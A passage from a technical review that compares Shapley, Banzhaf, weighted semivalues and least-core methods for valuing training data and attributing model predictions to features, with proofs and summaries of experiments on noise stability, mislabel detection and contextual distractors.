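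Banzhaf values have a clearer computational advantage over Shapley values in some special cases. A k-nearest-neighbors classifier labels a new item by a vote among the k most similar training examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that computing exact Banzhaf values for such classifiers is #P-hard in general, which makes a fast method for every case very unlikely. When all votes have equal weight, however, they give an algorithm that counts the coalitions in which an example changes the result without having to list them. It takes time proportional to nk², which is linear in the number of training examples, n. They report that it is faster than the corresponding exact methods for Shapley values.

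### A noise model that favors other weights

The safety margin treats errors as equally likely in coalitions of every size. Li and Yu (2023) instead let the noise depend on which players are present. A full description of such noise would need a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix of covariances between coalitions. Li and Yu reduce this to three numbers by giving each player two random factors, one for when the player is absent and one for when it is present. The noise in v(S) is the product of the n factors that apply. The three numbers are the variance σ₁₁ of the "absent" factor, the variance σ₂₂ of the "present" factor, and their covariance σ₁₂. They call this Kronecker noise because the Kronecker product builds the large matrix from the 2 × 2 matrix of these numbers.

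For a weighted Banzhaf value with presence probability t, the variance of each player's score is then

$$(\sigma_{11} + \sigma_{22} - 2\sigma_{12}) \bigl[ (1-t)^2 \sigma_{11} + 2t(1-t)\,\sigma_{12} + t^2 \sigma_{22} \bigr]^{\,n-1}.$$

The expression in square brackets is the variance of a mixture of the two factors, and it is smallest at

$$t^* = \frac{\sigma_{11} - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_{11} + \sigma_{22} - 2\sigma_{12}}.$$

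Li and Yu prove that, if σ₁₂ is smaller than both variances, this weighted Banzhaf value is the most robust semivalue under their model, and uniquely so when there are more than three players. They measure robustness by the largest possible entropy, or overall uncertainty, of the score list. If σ₁₁ = σ₂₂, every coalition is equally noisy and t* = 1/2, which agrees with Wang and Jia. If players add more noise when present than when absent, t* falls below 1/2 and the most robust semivalue gives more weight to small coalitions.

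With ten players, σ₁₁ = 0.5, σ₂₂ = 1.5 and σ₁₂ = 0, the best choice is t* = 1/4, and the standard Banzhaf scores have about 13 times the variance of the scores at t*. But these parameters also make the noise variance of the full set 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times that of the empty set, because the model multiplies one factor per player. Few real training procedures would behave like that. When Li and Yu fitted their model to the noise of small classifiers trained on ten examples, t* was 0.526 and 0.534 on two datasets, very close to the 0.5 that gives the standard Banzhaf value.

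Li and Yu's criterion also measures only the noise in the scores. A rule can have low noise because it relies on coalitions in which the players hardly differ, and it may then rank them no better than a noisier rule. Li and Yu accept that the most robust semivalue need not be the best at finding bad data. An auditor who can do repeated runs can at least check the assumption that matters most by measuring a few small and a few large coalitions several times each. If the results vary much more for the large coalitions, the auditor has a reason to choose t below 1/2. If they vary much less, there is a reason to choose t above 1/2.

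## Experiments on valuing training data

The theorems on noise predict that Banzhaf rankings of training examples should be the most stable when training is noisy. This is hard to test on real data because nobody knows the true value of a training example. Researchers therefore test the scores indirectly, by repeating the valuation, planting known errors in the data, or using the scores to change the training set and retraining the model.

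### What the standard tests can show

In a seed test, researchers compute every score with several random seeds and compare the rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The result depends on what the seeds control. *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation* (Semmler and de Benito Delgado, 2024) distinguishes randomness in training, in the choice of held-out examples used to measure accuracy, and in the sampling of coalitions. In its experiments, leave-one-out gave practically the same ranking every time, because most of the models train deterministically and the data stayed fixed.

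A seed test shows whether a second auditor would get the same ranking, but not whether the ranking is good. For example, sorting the examples by file name would pass. Seed tests also keep data preparation fixed, so they don't show how it affects the ranking. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025), changing the method of filling in missing values reordered the examples under Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out.

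In a label-detection test, researchers give a random share of the training examples wrong labels, score every example, and mark the same share with the lowest scores as suspect. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Because the marked and mislabeled sets are the same size, F1 equals the fraction of wrong labels found. Random guessing gives about 0.1 if 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.2 if 20% are. The right answer is known, but the test only measures how well low scores identify randomly assigned wrong labels. Real labeling errors are rarely random, an engineer does not know how many there are, and a correctly labeled example can still be useless or harmful.

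In other tests, researchers retrain the model after removing the highest-scoring examples and check whether accuracy falls faster than after random removal. Alternatively, they train on only the top-scoring examples or show the model high-scoring examples more often. These tests are closest to what an engineer wants from the scores, but they evaluate a whole set of examples at once, so quite different rankings can do equally well. None of the tests can show whether an example with twice the score deserves twice the payment.

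### The first experiments with the Banzhaf value

The experiments from 2022 to 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, but later comparisons still start from them. Wang and Jia took 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and gave five of them wrong labels. They scored all 20 images in five runs, using a neural network's held-out accuracy and changing only the randomness of training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. Under leave-one-out and Shapley, an image's score varied between runs by more than its own size, and the scores of mislabeled and correctly labeled images overlapped heavily.

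Twenty images and five runs are weak evidence for a general claim, but a second experiment gave a similar result. Wang and Jia reduced the noise step by step by averaging each v(S) over more training runs, and used the average of 50 runs as a reference. Banzhaf rankings stayed closest to their reference, and their advantage over the other rules grew with the noise, as the safety margin predicts.

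Their label-detection results are much less one-sided. On 13 datasets with 10% of the labels flipped, Banzhaf had the best F1 score on six, Shapley on three and leave-one-out on one. On CIFAR-10, Banzhaf scored 0.22 and Shapley 0.152. Shapley scored higher than Banzhaf on Fraud, a dataset of card transactions (0.65 to 0.47), and on Wind, a dataset of weather measurements (0.57 to 0.36).

Beta Shapley had the best F1 on the remaining three datasets. Yongchan Kwon and James Zou had introduced it in 2022 to reduce noise by giving more weight to small coalitions. Wang and Jia could compute it for only nine of the datasets because its weights became numerically unstable with 1,000 or more examples. The versions that favor large coalitions did little better than guessing on eight of the nine, with F1 scores from 0.08 to 0.22. (On the ninth, the published table repeats the figures of the versions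 that favor small coalitions, which is probably a copying error.)

The reweighting test sampled each training example with a probability that depended on its score. Banzhaf weights gave the best accuracy on 10 of the 13 datasets and tied for best on another. Most of the gains were small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.2% with Banzhaf weights, 63.5% with Shapley weights and 60.9% with equal weights. Shapley weights did no better than equal weights on six of the datasets.

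On Fraud and Wind, Shapley values identified many more of the wrong labels, but Banzhaf weights produced more accurate models. A method's success at one task is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed at the other, even on the same dataset.

### How a stable ranking can be less useful

Li and Yu reported a much larger comparison in 2023, covering 20 datasets, most with 1,000 training examples. They repeated every valuation with ten seeds. They flipped 20% of the labels and tested weighted Banzhaf values with presence probabilities from 0 to 1, including the standard 0.5.

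Standard Banzhaf rankings were more stable than Shapley rankings on all 20 datasets. Their rank correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.97, while Shapley's ranged from 0.00 to 0.33. But among Banzhaf values with different presence probabilities, the standard one, which uses 0.5, was the most stable on only one dataset. The most stable probability was below 0.5 on 16 datasets and above it on three. Li and Yu picked the best of 21 probabilities after seeing the results, so some of the advantage over the standard value comes from hindsight.

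The most stable rule was never the best at finding wrong labels. On the synthetic dataset 2dplanes, the weighted Banzhaf value was most stable with a presence probability of 0.80, but it detected wrong labels best with a probability of 0.05, reaching an F1 of 0.61. The standard Banzhaf value had a higher rank correlation than the Shapley value (0.84 against 0.26) but a lower F1 (0.35 against 0.41).

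With 1,000 examples, a probability of 0.8 means training on about 800 of them, and 0.05 means training on about 50. One wrong label probably does more visible harm among 50. The best probability for detecting wrong labels was 0.05 on 13 of the 20 datasets and 0.15 or less on 17.

On Bioresponse, a dataset of molecules, the most stable rule had a presence probability of 0, which means it scores each example by training a model on that example alone. Its ranking was almost perfectly reproducible, with a rank correlation of 0.997, but it takes no account of how the example works in combination with others.

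Li and Yu's comparison of Banzhaf with Shapley also doesn't separate the effect of the solution concept from the effect of the estimator. They used 400,000 evaluations for each. With sample reuse, every evaluation contributes to every example's Banzhaf score. Their Shapley estimator adds examples one at a time in random order, so 400,000 evaluations cover only about 400 orderings of 1,000 examples. Some of Shapley's instability therefore came from sampling error, which better estimators published since would reduce.

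Under these conditions, Banzhaf had a higher F1 than Shapley on 18 datasets, tied on one and lost on one. The version of Beta Shapley that most strongly favors small coalitions beat Shapley on 19 datasets and beat standard Banzhaf on seven.

### A reproduction study that added the least core

Semmler and de Benito Delgado set out to reproduce a 2022 paper on classwise Shapley, a variant that separates an example's effect on its own class from its effect on other classes. They added the Banzhaf value and the least core to the comparison. They used nine datasets, most with 500 training examples, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

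Banzhaf's strongest results came from removing the highest-scored examples. Accuracy fell faster under Banzhaf than under classwise Shapley on eight of the nine datasets, all except Covertype, whose seven classes differ greatly in size. Banzhaf used 5,000 evaluations, while Shapley and Beta Shapley used about 125,000.

Banzhaf's weakest task was finding wrong labels. When Semmler and de Benito Delgado flipped 20% of the labels, Banzhaf did poorly, while ordinary Shapley matched or beat classwise Shapley on most datasets. Their tentative explanation is that small coalitions contain few of the wrong labels, and in large coalitions each wrong label has a negligible effect. Li and Yu's results for small presence probabilities fit this explanation. However, Beta Shapley also favors small coalitions, and it did much worse than ordinary Shapley in Semmler and de Benito Delgado's study but better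 in Li and Yu's.

Across the 20 runs, no examples were consistently among the highest scorers under Shapley or Beta Shapley, even though Shapley was good at finding wrong labels. These results are compatible because the stability test used the top of the ranking and the label test used the bottom. Many useful examples have nearly equal scores, so small errors can reorder them. Banzhaf was generally more stable, but Semmler and de Benito Delgado describe stability as poor for all methods. Because the models trained deterministically, they attribute the instability to the limited number of sampled coalitions.

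The least core failed the removal test on several datasets, although it matched Banzhaf on Phoneme, a speech dataset. This is not a fair test of the solution concept, because Semmler and de Benito Delgado used constraints for only 5,000 coalitions. A budget similar to Shapley's would have required about 125,000, but their solvers often failed to converge. Scores that satisfy 5,000 constraints may give coalitions outside the sample much less than their value.

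### Exact scores without training noise

In all these experiments, a rule could do badly because its exact scores were poor guides or because the researchers had estimated them inaccurately. Zhang and colleagues removed this ambiguity in 2026 by using k-nearest-neighbors classifiers. These involve no random training, and fast algorithms can compute their Shapley and Banzhaf scores exactly.

On 12 datasets with 5% of the labels flipped, exact Shapley scores had a higher F1 than exact Banzhaf scores on eight and the same F1 on four. Shapley's leads were small, ranging from 0.03 to 0.09. The recall figures in the full version of the paper are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that each test involved only eleven flipped examples. Finding one more of these raises F1 by 0.06, so the direction of the difference across the datasets is better evidence than its size on any one of them.

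Six datasets appear in all three label-detection tables. Each cell below gives the F1 score for Banzhaf, then for Shapley. The scores are not comparable between columns because each column has a different share of flipped labels.

| Dataset | Wang and Jia, 10% flipped | Li and Yu, 20% flipped | Zhang and colleagues, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2dplanes | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.30 |
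| CPU | 0.35 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.39 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| MNIST | 0.19 / 0.14 | 0.63 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.36 |
| Phoneme | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.18 / 0.27 |
| Pol | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.55 / 0.39 | 0.09 / 0.18 |
| Wind | 0.36 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Only 2dplanes has the same winner in every column. On Wind, Wang and Jia found a large lead for Shapley, while Li and Yu found a large lead for Banzhaf. Banzhaf did best in the column with noisy training and a fixed budget of evaluations, and it never led in the column with exact scores. This suggests that its advantage at detecting mislabeled examples comes from being less affected by noise and sampling, not from ranking those examples lower when scores are exact. The models also differ between the columns, so the comparison cannot prove this.

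In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the choice of value function mattered more than the choice of rule. The results above use a "hard" value function, which is 1 if the neighbors' vote gives the right label and 0 otherwise. A "soft" version is the fraction of neighbors with the right label. On Pol, a telecommunications dataset, switching from exact Banzhaf to exact Shapley raised F1 from 0.09 to 0.18, and switching Shapley's value function from hard to soft raised it to 0.42. Soft Shapley beat hard Shapley on 11 of the 12 datasets.

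But the method that finds the most wrong labels may not find the most damaging ones. If correctly labeled examples outnumber a mislabeled one in its neighborhood, they outvote it, and the hard value function barely penalizes it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of the lowest-scored examples and measuring accuracy again. With soft Shapley, the first few changes often made no difference to the model, even though many of the labels had been wrong, whereas accuracy rose significantly with hard Banzhaf. An engineer who pays experts to check suspect examples may therefore prefer the hard Banzhaf list, although it contains fewer planted errors.

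When Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-scored examples, hard Banzhaf and hard Shapley were both often among the best methods. When they instead built a training set from the highest-scored examples, all the game-theoretic methods performed about equally. The methods differed most clearly in computing time. The exact hard Shapley algorithms could not finish scoring 10,000 examples within ten hours, while the Banzhaf algorithm for equally weighted votes handled a million in that time.

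### Which rankings of methods have held up

Banzhaf rankings have been more stable than Shapley rankings in every study here that compared the two under noise or sampling error. The result held for neural networks and logistic regression. It applies to the estimators researchers used at the time, which favored Banzhaf. Li and Yu's experiments contradicted the stronger claim that the standard Banzhaf value is the most stable semivalue.

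Leave-one-out is still weak at finding wrong labels. It came first on one of Wang and Jia's datasets but never beat exact Shapley in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Rules that give more weight to small coalitions have usually found more wrong labels than rules that give more weight to large ones, but this does not hold for every implementation, since Beta Shapley did poorly in the reproduction study.

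No ranking of Shapley and Banzhaf for label detection has held up across experiments. Banzhaf's lead in removing influential examples persisted in the reproduction study, where its competitors had noisy estimates, but largely disappeared when Zhang and colleagues compared exact scores. There is too little evidence at adequate sample sizes to rank the least core.

### When the highest scorers make a poor training set

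Early studies often tested data selection on datasets with added errors. In 2026, Tian and colleagues found that on datasets without added errors, the examples with the highest Shapley scores often made a training set no better than a random one, and sometimes a worse one. Banzhaf and other semivalues had the same problem. Shapley selection improved as the researchers flipped more labels, because the scores are much better at separating bad examples from good ones than at choosing among good ones.

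Accuracy combines many different tasks, so training examples that help the model with different cases can have the same Shapley score. For example, Tian and colleagues describe two training examples in the Pol dataset that both scored 0.0036. When they computed separate scores for each held-out example, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.176.

Their alternative, NASH, keeps the separate scores. For each held-out example z, let φᵢ(z) be training example i's Shapley score when the value function is whether the model classifies z correctly. NASH looks for a set M of m training examples that maximizes

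$$\sum_{z} -\exp\Bigl(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(z)\Bigr),$$

where λ > 0 controls how quickly the benefit of further help with the same z declines. The algorithm adds one training example at a time, always choosing the one that increases this sum the most. The separate scores need no extra training runs, because measuring accuracy already requires checking every held-out example.

For example, suppose training examples a and b each score 1 on the first held-out case and 0 on the second, while c scores 0 on the first and 0.9 on the second. Examples a and b have the highest total scores, but neither helps with the second case. With λ = 1, the NASH sum is −1.14 for a and b together and −0.77 for a and c, so NASH selects a and c.

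NASH beat Shapley selection and random selection in all of Tian and colleagues' main comparisons, with and without added noise. It also improved selection with Banzhaf and Beta Shapley scores. Leave-one-out remained worse than Shapley and Banzhaf even with NASH. A version of Beta Shapley that favors small coalitions did better only when the selected set was very small. The failure of top-score selection therefore comes more from adding up scores than from any one semivalue.

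### Models too large to retrain

Tian and colleagues' largest experiments fine-tuned BERT and Llama-2-7B, language models from 2018 and 2023, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. They describe this as the largest scale they know of in work on efficient Shapley values for data. Even here, they did not fine-tune the model on every sampled coalition. They used FreeShap, which replaces fine-tuning with a calculation:

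1. For each example, compute how the pretrained model's output would change with a small change in each of its weights.
2. Measure the similarity of two examples by the dot product of these lists of changes.
3. Predict the label of a held-out example z from the labels of the examples in S, using kernel regression:

$$f_S(z) = K(z,S)\,K(S,S)^{-1}\,Y_S.$$

Here K contains the similarities and Y_S contains the labels. Evaluating a new coalition only requires selecting its rows and columns of K and solving a linear system. The approximation works best when fine-tuning would change the weights only slightly, so it is less suitable for long training runs that change them substantially.

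Other methods avoid retraining. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes one method that transfers values from a simple classifier that uses the language model's internal representations, and another that prompts a language model to estimate the values directly. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) explains that In-Run Data Shapley divides the credit for each training update and adds up the results. Its scores describe one run, whereas the usual value function describes what would have happened if the model had trained on another set from the beginning.

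Scores computed with a model that is quick to train may not work well for other models. In their reproduction study, Semmler and de Benito Delgado computed scores with logistic regression and used them to choose which examples to remove from other models' training sets. The scores worked fairly well for a neural network, where Banzhaf did better than classwise Shapley on eight of nine datasets. For gradient-boosted decision trees, every method was ineffective on five of the nine. The researchers found no dataset property that predicted when the scores would fail to transfer.

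*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) replaces retraining with sampling from the finished model for large image generators. The players are contributors whose data correspond to particular prompts, such as artists' names. The researchers estimate a coalition's value, v(S), by generating images only from its members' prompts and measuring their quality or variety. They prove that the error in this estimate is small if retraining on the coalition's data would hardly change the images for those prompts. In tests with Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, their method predicted the behavior of models trained on new coalitions better than earlier attribution methods.

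The proof's condition leaves out one kind of contribution. Suppose training on one artist's pictures improves the brushwork in the model's images for another artist's prompts. The finished model keeps this improvement when Lu and colleagues leave the first artist out of a coalition, so the first artist gets no credit for it.

Another approach is to predict v(S) from a limited number of real evaluations. *DUPRE* (2025) compared predicted Banzhaf scores with exact ones for eight data owners. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary correlation was 0.98, but Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs are in the right order, was only 0.70. This means about four of the 28 pairs of owners were in the wrong order. Such predictions may be good enough for approximate payments but still misrank owners with similar scores.

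It becomes harder to separate the scores as the number of owners grows. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, kept one owner's dataset fixed and added more owners from a common population. If the owner has n_i examples and the average owner has n̄, joining k others changes the mix of data by a fraction of about n_i/(k n̄). Averaging over all coalition sizes gives

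$$\phi_i \approx \frac{n_i c_i}{\bar n} \cdot \frac{1}{I}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{I-1}\right),$$

where I is the number of owners and c_i measures how much the value function improves as the mix moves towards this owner's data. The factor after the dot falls from 0.28 with ten owners to 0.0075 with 1,000. Random variation in accuracy between training runs does not shrink in the same way, which helps explain why rankings of many examples are so unstable.

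Tamine and colleagues propose this formula as a reference for testing estimators when exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute. The same argument gives a Banzhaf score of roughly 2n_i c_i/(n̄I), because a typical coalition contains half of the owners. Both scores are proportional to n_i c_i, so the two rules should mostly rank owners the same way in very large games of this kind. The result requires a smooth value function that depends only on the mix of data, not its amount. This implies that an owner who supplies more of the same data adds nothing, which is often untrue in practice.

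Researchers can avoid approximations by grouping training examples into a few players. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes such a game for a model that learns arithmetic step by step. The training expressions contained two to five operators, and the researchers split the expressions with each operator count in half to make eight players. They trained 768 models, three seeds for each of the 256 coalitions, and measured performance every two passes through the data. They could then compute Shapley values without sampling coalitions or approximating retraining.

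The scores changed during training. For problems with five operators, the training data with three and four operators contributed most early on, and then their contributions leveled off or declined. The five-operator data became dominant later. Some interactions between groups also changed sign, so two groups that helped each other at one stage could interfere with each other at another. Scores for the finished model would therefore have been a poor guide to which data to use early in training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related argument that the examples that influenced a language model most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

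## Experiments on input features, context passages and model components

Removing an input feature, a passage or an attention head requires no retraining, so researchers can evaluate many more coalitions than in data valuation. In games with up to about fifteen players, they can often evaluate all of them. This lets them directly compare the averaging rules and the least core. Most such comparisons so far concern input features, while studies of passages and network components usually apply a single rule.

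### A patch that helps only when the picture is incomplete

Suppose a classifier scores how strongly a picture shows a cat. Patches A and B each show half of the cat, and patch D shows a red marker. The classifier recognizes the cat only when it sees both halves, and it has a weak tendency to answer "cat" when it sees the marker with little else:

- v(A) = v(B) = 0
- v(D) = v(AD) = v(BD) = 2
- v(AB) = 10
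- v(ABD) = 8

Nagarajan and colleagues call a patch like D a contextual distractor, meaning a feature, or a group of features treated as one player, that lowers the value when added to all the others. Here, adding the marker to the complete cat lowers the score from 10 to 8. The classifier may still answer "cat", so checking its answers would not reveal the problem.

| Rule | A | B | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
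| Leave-one-out | 6 | 6 | −2 | 10 |
| Shapley | 11/3 | 11/3 | 2/3 | 8 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Least core | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 | 8 |

D adds 2 to the empty picture, to A alone and to B alone, and subtracts 2 from A and B together. The Banzhaf value is the average of these four numbers, which is 1. The Shapley value is 2/3 because it gives more weight to the empty picture and to A and B together.

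Two constraints determine D's score in the least core. D alone is worth 2, so it must receive at least 2 − ε. A and B together are worth 10 without D, so they must receive at least 10 − ε. The total is 8, which leaves at most ε − 2 for D. Both constraints can hold only if ε is at least 2, and at ε = 2 D's score must be 0.

All of these scores for D are correct. A contextual distractor is defined as a feature with a negative leave-one-out score, so an auditor who already suspects the marker can confirm the harm with two evaluations. But leave-one-out would not show that the marker can produce a "cat" score by itself. The least core's score of 0 is a compromise between the marker's contribution of +2 alone and −2 in the complete picture, and neither contribution can be recovered from that score.

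### When averaging gives a distractor more credit

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much more a semivalue gives to a distractor than the least core does. Let r_j be the average amount that D adds to coalitions of j other features, out of m. They assume that D becomes less helpful as more of the picture appears, so r₀ ≥ r₁ ≥ … ≥ r_m. For a semivalue with size weights w_j and any list x in the least core,

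$$\phi_D - x(D) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=0}^{m} w_j\,(r_j - r_m) \;-\; \varepsilon^*,$$

where ε* is the largest shortfall in the least core.

The proof uses only one of the least core's constraints. Let C be the set of all features except D. The least core gives C at least v(C) − ε*, and all scores add up to v(N), so D receives at most v(N) − v(C) + ε*, which is r_m + ε*. The semivalue gives D the weighted average of the r_j, and subtracting r_m + ε* from this average gives the bound. In the patch game, r is (2, 2, −2) and ε* is 2, so the guaranteed gap for Shapley is 8/3 − 2 = 2/3, which is also the actual gap.

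Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that giving more weight to larger coalitions lowers the distractor's score. In the patch game, the weighted Banzhaf value gives D a score of 2 − 4p² when each other patch is present with probability p. The score falls from nearly 2 when p is near 0 to nearly −2 when p is near 1, and it equals the least core's score of 0 at p ≈ 0.71.

The ε* in the bound limits the cases in which the theorem guarantees a positive gap. Since the least core must also give D at least r₀ − ε*, the shortfall ε* is at least (r₀ − r_m)/2. If D's contribution declines in equal steps from r₀ to r_m, the first term of the bound is also (r₀ − r_m)/2 for Shapley and Banzhaf, so the guaranteed gap is zero or negative. The theorem guarantees that these two rules give D more than the least core does only if D helps at most coalition sizes and becomes harmful only in large coalitions.

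### Tests with markers and natural images

To test this on real classifiers, Nagarajan and colleagues trained two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. They added a red marker to every dog picture, 30% of the cat pictures and no bird pictures, which made the marker a sign of a dog. They divided cat pictures into 64 patches each and used the network's raw score for "cat" as the value function.

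For each network, they kept 100 marked cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat score in the weakest fifth of sampled contexts and lowered it in the strongest fifth. The average effects in these two groups of contexts were +0.35 and −0.37 for ResNet-50, and +0.92 and −1.33 for ViT-B/16. The table shows the average score of the patches the marker covered.

| Network | Shapley | Banzhaf | Least core |
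|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 |

On ResNet-50, the Banzhaf value was much closer to the least core than to the Shapley value. In a second test, the whole marker was one player and the presence probability p was varied. As p rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the marker's score fell from 0.457 above the least core to 0.145 below it for ResNet-50, and from 1.742 above to 0.093 below for ViT-B/16. A weighted Banzhaf value can therefore reproduce the least core's average score for the marker, but the required p differs between the two networks, and an auditor would not know it in advance.

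Nagarajan and colleagues approximated the least-core scores in these tests using constraints for 6,400 random coalitions. Each coalition included each of the 64 patches with probability 1/2, so nearly all had between 16 and 48 patches. The theorem's proof relies on the coalition of all patches outside the marker, which such a sample practically never includes. The experiment therefore shows that this approximation gives the marker less credit than Shapley does, but not that the theorem explains why.

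They then looked for natural distractors in Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs in which human annotators marked features that are not part of the main object. They kept regions that raised the correct class's score in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones. As controls, they used 200 other regions per network that affected the prediction without this reversal.

| Network | Regions | Shapley | Least core | Shapley higher |
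|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 354 distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 controls | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 108 distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 200 controls | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire when most of the stove was already visible lowered the "stove" score from 9.0 to 7.8. The fire's Shapley value was still 3.60, while the least core assigned it 0.85.

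The least core also gave distractors positive scores on average, so an auditor who saw only those scores would conclude that the fire supports the answer "stove". The difference between the Shapley and least-core scores is more informative. The ResNet-50 results imply that flagging every region with a higher Shapley score than least-core score would catch 82.5% of the distractors and wrongly flag 33.1% of the controls. However, the researchers had found the distractors by measuring marginal contributions in weak and strong contexts, and an auditor with a particular region in mind could run that test directly.

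### Which list to choose and which coalitions to check

The least core determines D's score in the patch game but not A's or B's. It allows any split of the total of 8 between A and B, including 8 and 0, even though they are interchangeable. Kera and colleagues studied how much it matters which list of scores is chosen and what happens when researchers check only some of the coalitions.

The experiment used 60 generated games, each with 10 or 14 players. Some players were useful, some were distractors and some had no effect. The distractors added a little value in most coalitions but reduced a bonus that appeared when enough useful players were present. The table shows how well each method ranked the distractors below all other players, measured by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect result. "Any list" means whichever least-core list the solver happened to return.

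| Coalitions used | Shapley | Least core, any list | Egalitarian least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.794 | 0.826 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 0.689 | 0.827 | 0.967 |
| 10% | 0.546 | 0.824 | 0.879 |

Sampling impaired the identification of useful players much less. With 10% of the coalitions, the egalitarian least core still identified them with an average precision of 0.983.

The patch game shows why harm is easier to miss. The only evidence against the distractor, D, is that the coalition {A, B} is worth 10 without it. If the sample omits just that coalition out of the eight, the remaining constraints require only that D receive at least 2 and that A and B each receive at least 0. The largest shortfall is then 0, and the egalitarian least core gives each patch 8/3, which raises D's score from 0 to the same level as the two halves of the cat.

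In Kera and colleagues' games, the egalitarian least core computed from 10% of the coalitions found distractors better than the Shapley value computed from all coalitions. But they designed these games to contain distractors, and 10% of the coalitions is far more than anyone could evaluate for a picture with 64 patches.

When computed from all coalitions, the Shapley value ranked the distractors in these games perfectly by how much harm they did, but gave only 64% of them negative scores. The egalitarian least core gave every distractor a negative score but put only a third of the pairs in the right order. It minimizes the sum of squared scores, which tends to make scores equal, and the researchers counted ties as errors.

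The nucleolus avoids many of these ties but takes much longer to compute. As a faster substitute, Kera and colleagues propose the entropic least core, which replaces the largest excess with a smooth approximation:

$$\min_{x}\ \eta \log \sum_{S \ne \emptyset, N} \exp\!\left(\frac{v(S) - x(S)}{\eta}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(N) = v(N).$$

Many coalitions influence the result when η is large, but when η is small the sum depends almost entirely on those with the largest shortfalls. Each η gives exactly one solution, which approaches the nucleolus as η approaches 0. In games with 16 players, this method took about five seconds. A standard nucleolus solver hit the one-hour limit in half of its runs and averaged 36 minutes in the rest. When it used all coalitions, the entropic method identified distractors as well as the egalitarian rule did, and it ranked them better by harm. But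 the method avoids the sampling problem only when it has the value of every coalition, so it shortens the optimization without reducing the number of model evaluations.

Kera and colleagues also used sampled versions of these rules to value training data. They removed up to 35% of the examples, highest-scored first, and measured average accuracy during the removal. It was 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points lower under the entropic least core than under Shapley on one dataset, and 0.3 to 0.6 points lower on the other. This favors the least core, though two datasets add only a little to the evidence on training data.

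### Why pairwise effects are not enough to separate the rules

When a game contains only effects of single players and pairs, the nucleolus equals the Shapley value. The proof by Delbianco and Tohmé is short. For any coalition S, let c(S) be the sum of the pair effects between a member of S and a player outside it. The full set is then worth v(S) + v(N∖S) + c(S), so for any list of scores that adds up to v(N),

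$$\bigl(v(S) - x(S)\bigr) + \bigl(v(N\setminus S) - x(N\setminus S)\bigr) = -c(S).$$

The excesses of a coalition and its complement have a fixed sum, so lowering one raises the other. The Shapley value splits every pair effect equally between its two players, which makes both excesses −c(S)/2. No allocation can make the larger excess lower than this, and the Shapley value achieves it for every coalition at once, so it is the nucleolus.

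This agrees with the gap theorem, which guarantees no gap when a feature's average contribution changes in equal steps as the coalition grows, as it does in a pairwise game. The equivalence does not hold in the patch game because that game has a three-way effect of −4. D's bonus of 2 and the cat's 10 would add up to 12, but the complete picture is worth 8.

Delbianco and Tohmé applied the theorem to a linear model of the prices of 807 mobile phones. Their value function is the variance of the model's predictions when only the features in S vary. For a linear model, this variance contains only single-feature and pairwise effects. They reported the range of scores each feature can receive in the core, where every coalition gets at least its own value. Customer ratings could receive from 30% to 63% of the variance, and the Shapley value and the nucleolus both gave them 47%, in the middle of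 that range.

A common summary of SHAP, the mean absolute score across individual predictions, gave the main camera 12.6%, but no allocation in the core gives it more than 8.9%. The excess comes from the summary, since the Shapley value of the variance game is in the core.

The second model, a collection of decision trees that forecasts retail orders from 15 features, has strong interactions among three or more features. Its core is empty, and the Shapley value lies outside the least core's range for six features. The largest difference is for profit margin, which scores −0.197 under the nucleolus and −0.011 under Shapley. Unit price, unit cost and margin are linearly dependent, so any two determine the third. The model had no skill on new data, but this doesn't invalidate the comparison because the scores describe what drives the forecasts, whether or not they are right.

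Delbianco and Tohmé fitted simpler games to a sample of 2,000 coalitions to test whether an auditor could avoid evaluating all 32,768. A game with only single and pair effects explained about 90% of the variance in the values of the other coalitions, but its nucleolus was wrong by up to 0.18. Adding three-way effects reduced the largest error to 0.02. When they instead required all interactions to be nonnegative, which guarantees a nonempty core, the fitted game had no interactions at all. Its scores were perfectly stable in the fitted game, but in the real game they gave one coalition less than its value by 0.72 of the total, so an auditor who receives a certificate of stability needs to know which game it refers to.

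### Ranking features by adding them one at a time

Li and colleagues used the inclusion AUC to compare how well different rules rank features for decision-tree models. For each of 12 datasets, they averaged the AUC over 100 inputs. They computed all semivalues exactly, so sampling error did not affect the comparison between Shapley and Banzhaf.

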